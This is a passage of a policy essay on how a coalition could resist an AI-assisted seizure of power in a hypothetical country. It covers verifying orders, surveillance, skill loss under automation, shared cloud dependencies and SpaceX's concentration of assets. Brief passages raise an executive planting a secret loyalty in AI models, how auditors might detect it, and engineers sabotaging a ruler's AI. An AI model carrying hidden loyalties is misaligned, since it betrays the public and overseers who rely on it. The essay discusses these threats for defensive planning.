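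Estmark's speaker could therefore rely on Starlink as long as Musk and the US government both favoured him or did not care. A coalition facing a controller in Washington could not, because American regulators license SpaceX and American agencies are among its biggest customers. A second operator helps only if it answers to a different government. Amazon is building a network, but it is American too. Eutelsat, whose shareholders include the French and British states, runs a smaller network than Starlink. Terminals for one network cannot use another's satellites, so the speaker's staff would need to buy both Starlink and Eutelsat terminals before a crisis. SpaceX can now also connect some ordinary phones without a dish, though Aceto and colleagues found no reports that anyone in Iran had managed to use this in January.

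### How would anyone know an order is real?

De Gaulle's soldiers recognised his voice, but a familiar voice is now weak evidence of who is speaking. The president's agents could send every battalion a fake recording of the speaker announcing his surrender, or a fake video of the neighbouring battalion joining the president. In terms of Granovetter's model, she could, without arresting anyone, lower each commander's estimate of how many others would resist.

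Early attempts to fake a leader's orders were poor. In March 2022 hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky told his soldiers to surrender. It looked wrong, and he quickly replied with a real one. Doubt about genuine recordings can be just as harmful. In January 2019 soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup after President Ali Bongo, who had suffered a stroke, gave an odd-looking New Year address that some opponents called a fake. Later analysis found no convincing evidence that it was fake.

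More and more people may also ask a chatbot what is happening. The political scientist Molly Roberts, interviewed by Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, points out that a few AI models are drawing audiences back together, as a few television channels once did, which makes censorship easier. Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication, is less worried that AI will persuade people in practice, because they have limited attention and competing sources. A blackout during a power grab would remove many of those sources, so her argument would be weakest then.

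A digital signature is the most exact remedy. The speaker's staff create a secret key and a matching public one. Software combines the secret key with the text of an order to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check on a phone without a connection. Changing one word makes the check fail, and a date and serial number stop the president from passing off last week's order as new. But soldiers need the right public key before the crisis, or the president will circulate her own and call it the speaker's. A signature also proves only that someone used the key, not that the speaker is free or that his order is lawful. Requiring two of three officials in different towns to sign would make coercion harder but would cause some delay.

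A radio announcer cannot easily read out a signature, which is hundreds of digits long, but can read out a prearranged code word. Each barracks could keep a sealed list of words, one for each day, and ignore any broadcast that lacks the right one. A single informer can ruin the system. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the BBC broadcast lines of a Verlaine poem to alert the French resistance, and German intelligence knew what they meant. The Allies were lucky that only one of the two German armies on that coast went on alert.

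Personal contact needs no special equipment. The infantry commander could call the speaker back on a number he has used for years and ask about a conversation that nobody recorded. This fails if the phones are dead, and it can fail if the president has read their messages, because her agents may know the answer. A courier who knows both men is better but slow, and one who has been arrested may come back with the president's message instead of the speaker's.

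In practice, most citizens will rely on someone they trust, such as a local editor or mayor, to verify the signature and tell them it is valid. The CNN Türk call worked somewhat like this, because viewers saw a presenter they knew speaking live with the president. That was harder to fake than a recording, but today an AI could imitate both people.

### Would surveillance make these channels unsafe?

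A working channel is no help if everyone who uses it is soon imprisoned. AI lets a government read far more messages than human censors could, and Roberts thinks it may also reduce the government's reliance on human watchers, who have their own motives. But AI surveillance makes many mistakes. Besides the false alarms that would overwhelm Estmark's police, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes models that go out of date as people change their slang, routes and apps, and local officials who adjust the figures to please their superiors. Roberts also cites political scientist Eddie Yang's argument that a censor's AI learns little about dissent from people who have long censored themselves, so it may miss dissent in a sudden crisis.

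Experience in China and Iran supports some of this. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that recorded protests in China have kept rising despite the country's cameras and filters, although surveillance may have prevented an unknown number of others. In Iran, cameras did not stop women from defying the dress code or crowds from filling the streets in January 2026, but the government survived by killing thousands of people.

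These errors would protect some members of Estmark's coalition much better than others. Software is bad at finding unknown dissidents among millions of people and much better at following someone already on file. The president knows who the speaker and the infantry commander are, and she can have her agents watch their relatives, drivers and old colleagues. A clerk who has never attended a protest is much safer.

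She could also narrow the search by deciding who gets online. In a pilot scheme at Tehran's Chamber of Commerce, merchants had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a pledge before they could use the international internet. If every legal user in Estmark had registered, the police could treat any other connection as suspect and would not need a sophisticated model to find an anonymous user.

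The statistical arguments also don't help someone who is transmitting. A direction finder locates a radio by measuring where its signal comes from, which requires no inference about anyone's opinions. Short messages, frequent moves and directional antennas make the radio harder to locate. Listeners give off almost no signal, so the coalition could broadcast one-way appeals to the public and have its few operators keep their replies brief. The speaker should still expect to lose some transmitters in the first week, and should keep spares across the border.

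## Which skills must people keep?

The speaker can order engineers by radio to restore power to a town, but the order is useless if none of them has ever done it without the president's software. People lose skills like this in ordinary years, when machines take over the work and nobody practises it, so a controller does not need to seize them. People may not notice the loss until they need the skills.

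The coalition would need three kinds of expertise, at different times.

| Expertise | When the coalition would need it | Who might have it in Estmark |
|---|---|---|
| Running essential services without the controller's AI | Within hours | Grid crews, hospital staff, pension clerks |
| Building and auditing AI | Within days or weeks | University researchers, engineers who have left AI companies, parliament's auditors |
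| Governing after a reversal | For years | Budget officials, judges, election staff, diplomats |

### Why a manual is not enough

Writing everything down may not be enough to preserve a skill. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, explains why, using interviews with American weapons designers and a comparison of several countries' bomb programmes. The designers had learned from experienced colleagues and from tests to make judgements about matters such as when to trust a computer simulation they knew to be imperfect. The paper calls this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people have not written down and perhaps cannot. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, the skill might be lost even though the documents survived, and anyone who started again would have to reinvent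 part of it.

Their history supports this, though not conclusively. The Soviet Union had a spy's detailed description of the American plutonium bomb and still needed four years after the war to test a copy. Some of that time was spent producing the plutonium, which even skilled designers would have needed.

In the 2000s, the United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a classified material it needed to refurbish the W76 nuclear warhead and had last made in the 1980s. Congress's auditors reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had left. Solving the problem cost $69 million and delayed the warheads by at least a year. Los Alamos scientists eventually found that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential. Fogbank's original makers had not known this, so even a complete record of what they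 knew would have left it out.

Estmark's pension office could have the same trouble. The handbook requires clerks to confirm that a pensioner is alive, but it doesn't mention that one district registers deaths two months late, which experienced clerks know. If an AI agent took over the files five years ago, it may have adapted to dozens of such exceptions without anyone updating the handbook. New clerks would learn better from a model on the coalition's own machines than from a handbook, but they could not learn from it about an exception that nobody had recorded.

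### Restoring Ukraine's power by hand

On 23 December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors took over their control systems and opened the circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The hackers also wiped computers and damaged the devices that connected control rooms to substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The distributors had to run parts of their networks with limited automation for months afterwards. Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway describe the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

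The speed of such a recovery depends heavily on the number of trained crews. Suppose Estmark has to visit 60 substations and each visit takes 45 minutes, including the drive. Ten crews would finish in four and a half hours, but two would need more than 22.

Ukraine is encouraging evidence that people can take back manual control of a power grid, but much weaker evidence that they could do the same with a government. The crews had worked on the equipment for years, their managers wanted them to succeed, the breakers could be operated by hand, and no soldiers kept them out of the substations. In a tax office that has moved entirely to AI agents, clerks could not take over unless somebody had kept the forms, the records and some simple software that they can use without the agents.

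### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at these centres performed without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so they had learned to find growths long before the AI arrived.

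Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons for caution. The patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. However, one known difference would tend to raise detection in the later group, which included more men, who have more adenomas.

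A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but that rise almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy.

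The Norwegian trial deserves more weight than the Polish study because the researchers planned it in advance and collected more data. However, it does not rule out a smaller effect than the Polish study found. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, compared with an estimated 31% in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

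Both studies may understate how much skill would be lost in a ministry. A doctor who uses the AI still holds the instrument and watches the screen, but a clerk whose files go to an agent stops doing the work altogether. Older research on disuse is less encouraging. Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled results from 53 articles and found that after more than a year without practice, the average person performed worse than about 92% of people had just after training. Mental skills faded faster than physical ones.

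Pilots show a similar pattern. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off some of the automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft mostly well, even though they seldom practised. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Estmark's grid engineers might likewise remember how to close a breaker but not which one to close first. Forgetting the order is more dangerous, because reconnecting too many customers at once can bring the network down again.

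New staff may never learn the work. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school students access to a chatbot during maths practice. On a later exam without chatbots, students who had used an ordinary one scored 17% worse than those who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those randomly assigned to use AI averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the rest. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which is the main task in auditing an AI system.

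These experiments lasted hours or weeks, and nobody has measured what ten years of automation does to a civil service. But the experiments do suggest that the way an office uses AI matters as much as the amount it uses.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan

On 23 April 2026, the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's "sectors and services" would move within two years to agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks on its own. The purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to *Mohammed bin Rashid reveals new UAE government framework to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), from the state news agency WAM.

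The target has since become vaguer. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that the strategy the cabinet approved in November aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" in 50% of operations, services and procedures. A procedure in which a clerk checks an agent's draft might count towards that figure. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of a UAE finance company, thinks 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, especially simple ones that handle many cases, but that trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. So it would be wrong to say that AI runs half of the UAE's government, or that it certainly will by April 2028.

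The government will judge ministers and directors partly on how fast they adopt the new system. It plans to train 80,000 federal employees to use agentic AI. Its other published targets cover secure hosting, faster work and more accurate results, but none of them measures whether staff could do the work if the agents stopped.

Ministers may also lose practice at judging policy. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes a Cabinet AI Advisor made up of 32 specialised assistants, which analyse policies and legislation and send ministers recommendations. Ministers can use such advice well if they have read the objections to a bill, but after ten years of approving recommendations, they may not be able to tell when an assistant has left out the main objection.

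The UAE is unusual mainly in announcing a single target. In June 2026 Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier reported that the US government had disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, 70% more than in the last year of the previous administration.

### The digital praetorians

A ruler who automates her ministries still needs people to look after the machines. In *The AI Autocrat* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Seva Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier argue that these people could become a new threat to her. Dictators have usually had to choose between competent subordinates, who may plot against them, and loyal ones, who govern badly. AI seems to remove the need to choose, because it can watch officials more closely or replace them. But the ruler then depends on a few engineers to build, repair and retrain the AI. Although she partly understood the thousands of officials it replaced, she does not understand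 these specialists and cannot judge their work.

Gunitsky and Schneier call these specialists "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' bodyguards. They decide which threats a surveillance system flags and how it presents them. During a revolt they could delay an alert by a few hours or let a camera feed fail, possibly without the ruler or her staff finding out why. In Lian's account, a ruler depends on the police officers who make arrests, but here she would depend on the engineers who choose whom to arrest.

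Russia's treatment of its programmers suggests that governments take this dependence seriously. When many left after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia offered those who stayed subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and it later exempted many of them from mobilisation. These measures also made economic sense, so they do not show that the Kremlin feared a plot.

Suppose 12 engineers in Estmark maintain the president's agents, and each independently has a 10% chance of being willing to sabotage them. The chance that at least one is willing is 72% (1 − 0.9¹²). If she vets the engineers until each has a 2% chance, that chance falls to 22%. She could vet 12 people far more carefully than a whole civil service, and she could require a second engineer to approve every change.

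Sabotage would also matter more than a strike. A strike by power workers may cut electricity the same day, but software keeps running after its engineers leave. Unrepaired flaws, broken hardware and outdated rules would cause the president problems gradually, perhaps over months. An engineer who wants to help the coalition in the first week would have to stay at work and commit sabotage, which is dangerous.

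Engineers would lose this check on the president if AI could maintain itself. If a system could repair its own code, test its successors and detect sabotage by engineers, the president would need only the people who replace failed chips, and eventually robots could do that too. In 2026, AI's judgement still lagged behind its coding ability, so engineers have leverage now but may lose it.

Many governments rent AI from abroad, so the engineers who could act as praetorians would not be their own employees. Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services are among the companies that will train the UAE's officials, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). A ruler may like that foreign engineers have fewer ties to local factions, but their employers answer to another government. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026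 showed how quickly a foreign government could interfere.

Engineers who abandon a ruler may still not help the public. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus. Estmark's 12 engineers could offer their services to the defence minister, or keep the passwords and demand a share of power from whoever wins. The speaker could offer them safety and pay if they changed sides, but he should have people of his own who can check what they hand over, so that he doesn't depend on the 12 engineers as the president did.

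### Governing after the president has gone

A coalition can remove the president and still be unable to run the country. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. If the new government decided to raise pensions and nobody could make the change, it would have authority but not control.

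Purging an old regime can strip a government of skills it needs, as happened in Iraq. In May 2003 the American-led occupation authority barred the top four ranks of the Baath Party from public jobs. Tens of thousands of people lost their posts, including teachers and specialists who had joined the party mainly to advance their careers, and this badly weakened ministries and schools. If Estmark's new government switched off every AI agent it distrusted, it could lose most of its workforce in an afternoon.

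It would be safer to first shut down the agents that could do the most harm, such as those that select people for arrest or draft decrees. Pension agents could keep working for a few months while clerks checked their payments, since pensioners notice missing money and complain.

Some governing skills survive because many people use them regularly. At each national election in Germany, several hundred thousand volunteers help count the ballots by hand. If Estmark did the same, it could hold an election soon after a reversal even if it trusted none of its computers. Few people practise writing a national budget or negotiating a treaty, so those skills are easier to lose. A finance ministry could have a small team prepare an outline budget each year, before anyone looks at the AI's version, and then compare the two.

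### Minimum staffing

A law could require each essential service to keep enough people to run it at a basic level. As a precedent, American nuclear power rules set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift. To keep an active licence, an operator must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. The second rule is the more useful model for Estmark, because a staffing minimum alone would count clerks who have not handled a file for three years and can no longer do the work.

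The cost need not be large if the service aims to do less. Estmark pays four million pensions, and most are the same every month, so clerks could start from last month's list. Suppose 2% of the files, or 80,000, change each month because of deaths, retirements and moves. A clerk who handles 20 a day would finish 400 a month, so the office would need 200 clerks. At 2,000 crowns a month each, doubled to cover offices and training, they would cost 9.6 million crowns a year, or about 0.02% of the country's tax revenue. Twenty services of that size would cost about 0.5%.

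Finance ministers would still want to cut these jobs, since in a normal year agents could do the clerks' work for almost nothing. The jobs would be easier to defend if the clerks had another use, such as hearing appeals against the agents' decisions. Appeals would also give them practice on difficult cases, where judgement fades fastest. A controller could still dismiss the clerks, but doing so quickly would be harder if they worked in ten towns for several employers.

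### How a drill would reveal lost capacity

A staffing list shows who has a job, and only a test shows whether they can do it. For the pension office, a drill might run like this:

1. Parliament's auditors set a minimum standard in advance, such as paying 95% of pensions correctly within five working days.
2. On a day the office does not expect, the auditors cut off the AI agents for a random sample of files. The agents process the same files out of the staff's sight, so that no pensioner loses money if the drill fails.
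3. The staff work from their own records, without help from the supplier. A few of the most experienced are told to stay at home.
4. The auditors record how many files each clerk finishes, how many payments are wrong, and every point at which work stops because someone lacks a password, a rule or the authority to decide.
5. The office fixes the faults, and the auditors repeat the test within a few months.

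Suppose the drill shows that clerks can now handle only eight files a day instead of 20, a drop that a list of job titles would not reveal. The 200 clerks would finish 32,000 of the month's 80,000 changes, leaving a backlog of 48,000 after one month and 96,000 after two. To keep up, the office would need 500 clerks or more practice for the 200 it has.

Managers may try to make a drill easy by running it in a quiet week or warning their staff, so the auditors should choose the date and publish the result. They should not publish the names of the best performers, because a future controller could use them to decide whom to dismiss or arrest first. A poor result also has some value to her, since it shows which services would collapse if the coalition switched off her agents. The auditors could publish only whether the service passed and give parliament the details in private.

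Drills take time as well as wages. If grid crews spent two days a quarter switching substations by hand, they would lose about 3% of their working year, and each exercise would carry some risk of an accidental blackout. The Ukrainian attack suggests that drills are worthwhile for electricity. The case for them is less clear in services that could safely close for a month, such as issuing fishing licences.

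### Technical staff for parliament, courts and AI companies

Parliament and the courts would need people who can audit AI, in addition to access to models. In the United States, the Office of Technology Assessment did related work from the 1970s until 1995, giving Congress technical advice with about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $20 million a year by the end. Congress then abolished it to save money. Its low cost did not protect it, so Estmark might do better to fund its auditors for several years at a time.

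Pay would be a bigger difficulty, because AI companies can offer engineers many times a public salary. Parliament could borrow specialists from universities and companies for a year or two, which would also keep its knowledge up to date. But an auditor who expects to return to a company may be lenient with it. A judge hearing a claim that the president had tampered with an AI tax agent should therefore be able to call an expert who works for neither her nor the agent's supplier.

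The ability to build advanced AI may be the hardest skill to keep, since only a few companies practise it. Forethought worries that these companies could replace most of their researchers with AI, leaving nobody to object to what their executives do. A law could require the companies to keep human researchers doing real work. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive and they spend 5% of their time working without it, the company directly loses 4.5% of its research output. At that share of their time, the direct loss cannot exceed 5%, however productive AI becomes. Companies in a close race might still resist, and a country that imposed the rule alone would worry about rivals that did not.

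Small projects without AI would preserve basic skills, but they might not teach anyone how the company's largest systems work. Researchers could also pick some of the AI's experiments at random each month, repeat them and explain the results to an outside auditor. If they could not, the company would know that its staff no longer understood its systems. Repeating the experiments would also make researchers more likely to notice an executive trying to plant a secret loyalty in the AI, provided the executive did not choose which experiments they saw.

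## Which of these assets would fail together?

Trained clerks can take over Estmark's pension office only if they can open the pension records. If those records are on the same commercial cloud as the regional bank's payment software and the speaker's email, one failure could make all three unavailable. Listing what each asset needs helps identify these shared dependencies.

| Asset | What it needs within hours | What it needs within weeks or months |
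|---|---|---|
| AI models | Chips to run on, and a sign-in system that recognises the user | Repairs, and audits for hidden loyalties |
| Computing power | Electricity, cooling and network links | Fuel, spare parts and engineers |
| Armed forces | Orders that commanders can verify | Wages, fuel and ammunition |
| Payment systems | Electricity, bank or cloud servers, and network links | Bank staff, and banknotes for the vaults |
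| Communications | Electricity at masts and exchanges | Technicians and replacement equipment |
| Skilled staff | A way to reach them, and access to their workplace | Wages, safety and practice |

Most of these needs depend on electricity. A generator for the pension service's 150 chips would burn roughly 1,100 litres of diesel a day, so a 30,000-litre tanker would last about four weeks. Somebody would then have to pay for another tanker and get it past the president's drones, so even a small data centre eventually depends on money and soldiers.

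Some of the dependencies also form loops. Grid crews use phones to coordinate a restart after a blackout, but phone masts need the grid once their batteries run out, often within hours. Bank staff need wages, which arrive through the payment system they operate. These loops cause little trouble while everything is running, but they can make a stopped system very hard to restart. The coalition needs something outside each loop to break it, such as battery-powered radios for the grid crews and cash for the bank staff.

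### The Amazon outage of October 2025

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, one of the main databases at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, became unreachable in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to software that keeps the database's internet address up to date. AWS ran three copies of this software at separate sites so the others could keep working if one failed. One copy fell behind and replaced a newer set of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted that old set. This left the database with no address, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

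AWS restored the database in under three hours, but by then the failure had spread to the system that manages its servers, which relied on the database. Once the database was back, that system had so many servers to re-register that its attempts expired before it could finish them, and AWS had no established procedure for this. New servers then started without working network connections, and automatic health checks took healthy equipment out of service. The whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

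The AWS outage hit organisations with nothing obvious in common. The Paypers lists the payment apps Venmo and Chime, the messaging app Signal, the AI company Perplexity and the website of Britain's tax authority. More than 4 million people reported problems, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon's AWS struggles to recover after major outage disrupts apps, services worldwide*. A coalition that relied on services like these would have lost a payment app, a messaging app and an AI service on the same night, although each had a different owner.

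Customers who had copied their database to another region could keep using the copy, but some administrators could not sign in to AWS's control panel even for regions that were working normally. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate customers because a system that checked their accounts was returning wrong results.

Servers that were running before the fault mostly kept running, but customers who needed new ones had to wait. The speaker's staff should therefore keep a small emergency service running all year rather than plan to start one in a crisis.

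The outage was an accident, and Amazon had a strong incentive to end it quickly. Someone who took over a cloud company could cause the same failures on purpose and stop engineers from fixing them.

### Why more holders may not help

Suppose five organisations in Estmark each have an open model and the machines to run it: the regional bank, a university, the port authority, a hospital and a provincial archive. The coalition needs at least two of them, one to do the work and another to check it. The president has a 50% chance of capturing each one.

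Let *n* be the number of holders, *c* the chance that she captures any one of them, and *s* the chance that she seizes something they all depend on, such as a cloud company that handles their sign-ins. Then:

chance of success = (1 − *s*) × [1 − *c*ⁿ − *n*(1 − *c*)*c*ⁿ⁻¹]

The term in brackets is 1 minus the combined probability that no holder survives or only one does. With five holders and no shared dependency, those two probabilities are 1/32 and 5/32, so the coalition has a 26/32, or 81%, chance of success. If the president also has a 40% chance of seizing the cloud company, and losing it disables all five holders, the coalition's chance of success falls to 0.6 × 81%, or 49%.

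Doubling the number of holders to ten raises this to only 59%. Even a thousand holders could not raise it above 60%, because the president stops all of them whenever she gets the cloud company.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least two holders survive |
|---|---|
| Five holders, no shared dependency | 81% |
| Five holders that all rely on one cloud company | 49% |
| Ten holders that all rely on it | 59% |
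| Five holders, two of which do not rely on it | 59% |
| Five holders without it, each with a 69% chance of capture | 49% |

Moving two of the five holders off the shared cloud therefore helps as much as finding five more holders, and would probably cost much less. But a small local system may be easier to break into than a large cloud company's. Leaving the cloud would stop being worthwhile if it raised each holder's own chance of capture from 50% to about 69%.

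The formula assumes that the captures are independent, which is doubtful even without a shared supplier. Suppose the president is equally likely to be well prepared or poorly prepared, and has a 70% chance of capturing each holder if well prepared and 30% if not. The average chance of capture is still 50%, but the coalition's chance of success drops from 81% to 72%, because a well-prepared president tends to capture several holders at once.

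An attacker can also defeat precautions that work well against accidents, by aiming at several sites at once. AWS divides each region into zones with separate data centres, far enough apart that one can take over if another has a fire or a power cut. In March 2026, strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates at once, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains, and many customers' recovery plans failed with them. In a statement quoted by Fintech News, AWS described structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting.

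Sharing a supplier does less harm when two assets are useless without each other. The pension service needs both a model and the pension records. Suppose Estmark has two copies of each and two cloud suppliers, and the president has a 40% chance of seizing each supplier, independently of the other. If each supplier holds a complete set, the service survives unless she seizes both, which gives it an 84% chance. Now suppose an official tries to spread the risk by pairing a model at one supplier with records at the other, and doing the reverse for the backup. Both sets then need both suppliers, and the chance of survival falls to 36%. Estmark would do better to keep a complete set at each supplier than to split each set between them.

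### SpaceX

Several kinds of asset can depend on the same company. SpaceX is the clearest example, because it has rockets, satellite communications, AI models, data centres and a large social network.

SpaceX's share prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), states that the company's rockets have carried more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023. In March 2026 the company operated about 9,600 Starlink satellites, roughly three quarters of all active satellites that can manoeuvre. Its Grok models and its social network, X, together had about 550 million monthly users. By the end of September its computing capacity had reached 1.7 gigawatts, almost three times that of a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*. SpaceX earns most of its AI revenue by renting out this capacity, according to KSL's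 *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*.

Musk expected to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the share sale. Most of his shares carry ten votes each, and holders of those shares elect a majority of the board. An investors' letter reported by Fortune (2026) points out that shareholders can remove him only if he votes for his own removal.

These facts give Musk the final say over who runs the company and what it tries to do, but they don't guarantee that he could use all its assets to seize power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* lists four things that anyone in control needs: the ability to set goals, a working way to observe and respond to events, enough capacity to overcome obstacles, and subordinates with compatible goals. Musk's votes secure only the first, so he would still need engineers to carry out an unlawful order, and some might refuse or tell the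 press. There is also no evidence that he plans to seize power.

Outsiders also limit what SpaceX can do. Starlink generally needs licences from the American communications regulator and from regulators in other countries to sell its service. Anthropic rents about 325,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and the contract lets it keep ownership of its models and data. After the first three months, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could physically cut Anthropic off much sooner, but that would break the contract and forfeit a great deal of income.

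The American government also depends on SpaceX, which launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions in 2025. *The Digital Gorilla* divides power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical forms, and SpaceX arguably has a good deal of each except authoritative power, since legal authority rests with the government. While the two disagree, they can restrain each other, because the government can withhold licences and SpaceX can withhold launches. If a controller in Washington had Musk's support, or could force him to obey, a coalition might simultaneously lose satellite links, a major public platform and part of its AI suppliers' computing power.

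Some of these dependencies are easy to miss. A court might use Anthropic's Claude to check Grok's work because rival companies make the two models, without realising that both may run on SpaceX's chips. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, Anthropic would lose capacity but probably not stop, because it has other cloud suppliers. Eutelsat's satellites give Estmark's speaker an alternative to Starlink, but SpaceX launched some of them after Russia stopped launching them in 2022. Eutelsat can keep its existing satellites working without SpaceX, but might need it to launch replacements years later.

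SpaceX could also be very useful to the speaker. It could supply satellite links, rented chips and a public platform, and Estmark's president could not seize the main facilities behind any of these services. The speaker could reasonably rely on SpaceX for one complete set of services, as long as a second set had no connection with the company.

The company may soon hold even more of these assets. Analysts quoted by KSL think it could merge with Tesla, Musk's car company, which is developing humanoid robots. Neither company has committed to a merger.

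### When each asset matters most

An asset that decides the outcome on the first night of a seizure may matter much less six months later. The last column of the table covers the case where machines have done most of the work for years, whether the automation came before or after the seizure.

| Asset | First days | Following months | After years of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and models | Useful for network defence and checking forged messages | Very important for audits and public services | Essential, because few people can do the work instead |
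| Armed forces with human officers | Often decisive, through refusal or delay | Protect territory and the people working there | Decisive only if the law has kept enough human units |
| Money and payment systems | Less urgent, because most people can wait for payday | Very important once wages and fuel bills fall due | Still needed to pay people, but weak as a way to restrain the controller |
| Communications | Often decisive, because people need to know that others are resisting | Needed for coordination and foreign support | Still needed, but with fewer human soldiers to persuade |
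| Human expertise | Urgent for electricity and hospitals | Needed in every office that stops using the controller's AI | Scarce, and very slow to rebuild |

The ratings are judgements, and a different crisis could change them. If the president froze bank accounts on a Friday evening, families without cash would need money by the weekend. Wages hardly mattered during the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, but Myanmar's resistance has needed money for years.

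Estmark has to prepare these assets in a different order from the one in which they would be used. It could stock radios and banknotes within a few months, but training an auditor takes years. It may therefore need to start with expertise, even though the speaker would use some of it last.

### Which assets can replace one another?

Some assets can replace others. Roughly 150 chips or 200 trained clerks could keep the pension service going. The chips stop without electricity and the clerks eventually stop without wages, so keeping both protects the service better than buying another 150 chips for the same building. Cash can replace a card network for groceries and wages, but not for a large purchase abroad. Radio can carry the speaker's orders if satellite links fail, but it cannot realistically carry four million pension files.

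Money can buy many of the missing assets, including foreign computing power, fuel and satellite terminals, but buying them takes time. It cannot replace a grid engineer's ten years of experience quickly enough, or reliably create a loyal battalion near the capital. AI can help an inexperienced engineer, but somebody still has to recognise when its advice would bring the grid down.

Communications can partly replace armed force in the first days, because the coalition does not have to fight soldiers it has persuaded to stay in barracks. It could not persuade machines that obey only the president, so it would need a way to disable them or a force able to resist them.

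### Testing everything at once

Staff drills can show whether clerks can do their jobs without AI, but they would miss a failure that involves several organisations. Parliament could test for that with an exercise over a long weekend. A team of former officials would play the president, using only a real president's powers, such as giving orders to companies, freezing accounts and dismissing people.

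1. Before the weekend, each participant lists its suppliers, and the president's team looks for one that several of them share.
2. At noon on Friday the team takes that supplier away. Engineers disconnect test copies of the systems and leave the live ones alone, so nobody loses electricity or a pension.
3. By midnight the speaker's staff must get a signed order to ten commanders and receive ten replies.
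4. On Saturday the staff process 1,000 copied pension files on the university's machines, with a second model checking the results. The team then takes away whatever they have come to rely on most.
5. On Sunday the regional bank hands cash to 200 volunteers, while a grid crew switches a training substation by hand.
6. Observers record every point at which work stopped, and trace it to a supplier, a person or a missing password.

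The team might find that the university's machines start normally but check every user against a sign-in service in the capital. The one engineer who can bypass the check has an internet phone, which has stopped working because it uses the same service. A drill at the university alone might have missed this if the engineer had been in the room.

Choosing failures at random would be a poor way to find such combinations. If the participants have 20 suppliers and each exercise removes three at random, a given pair has a 1.6% chance of being removed together. With one exercise a year, it would take more than 60 years on average to test that pair. The team should therefore work through all 190 pairs on paper first and save the live exercise for those that look most dangerous.

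Troops should join by radio and map, because an exercise that moved soldiers towards parliament could frighten people or give cover to a real plot. The speaker's staff should practise with their actual codes and contacts at least once, since a successful test with borrowed equipment would prove little.

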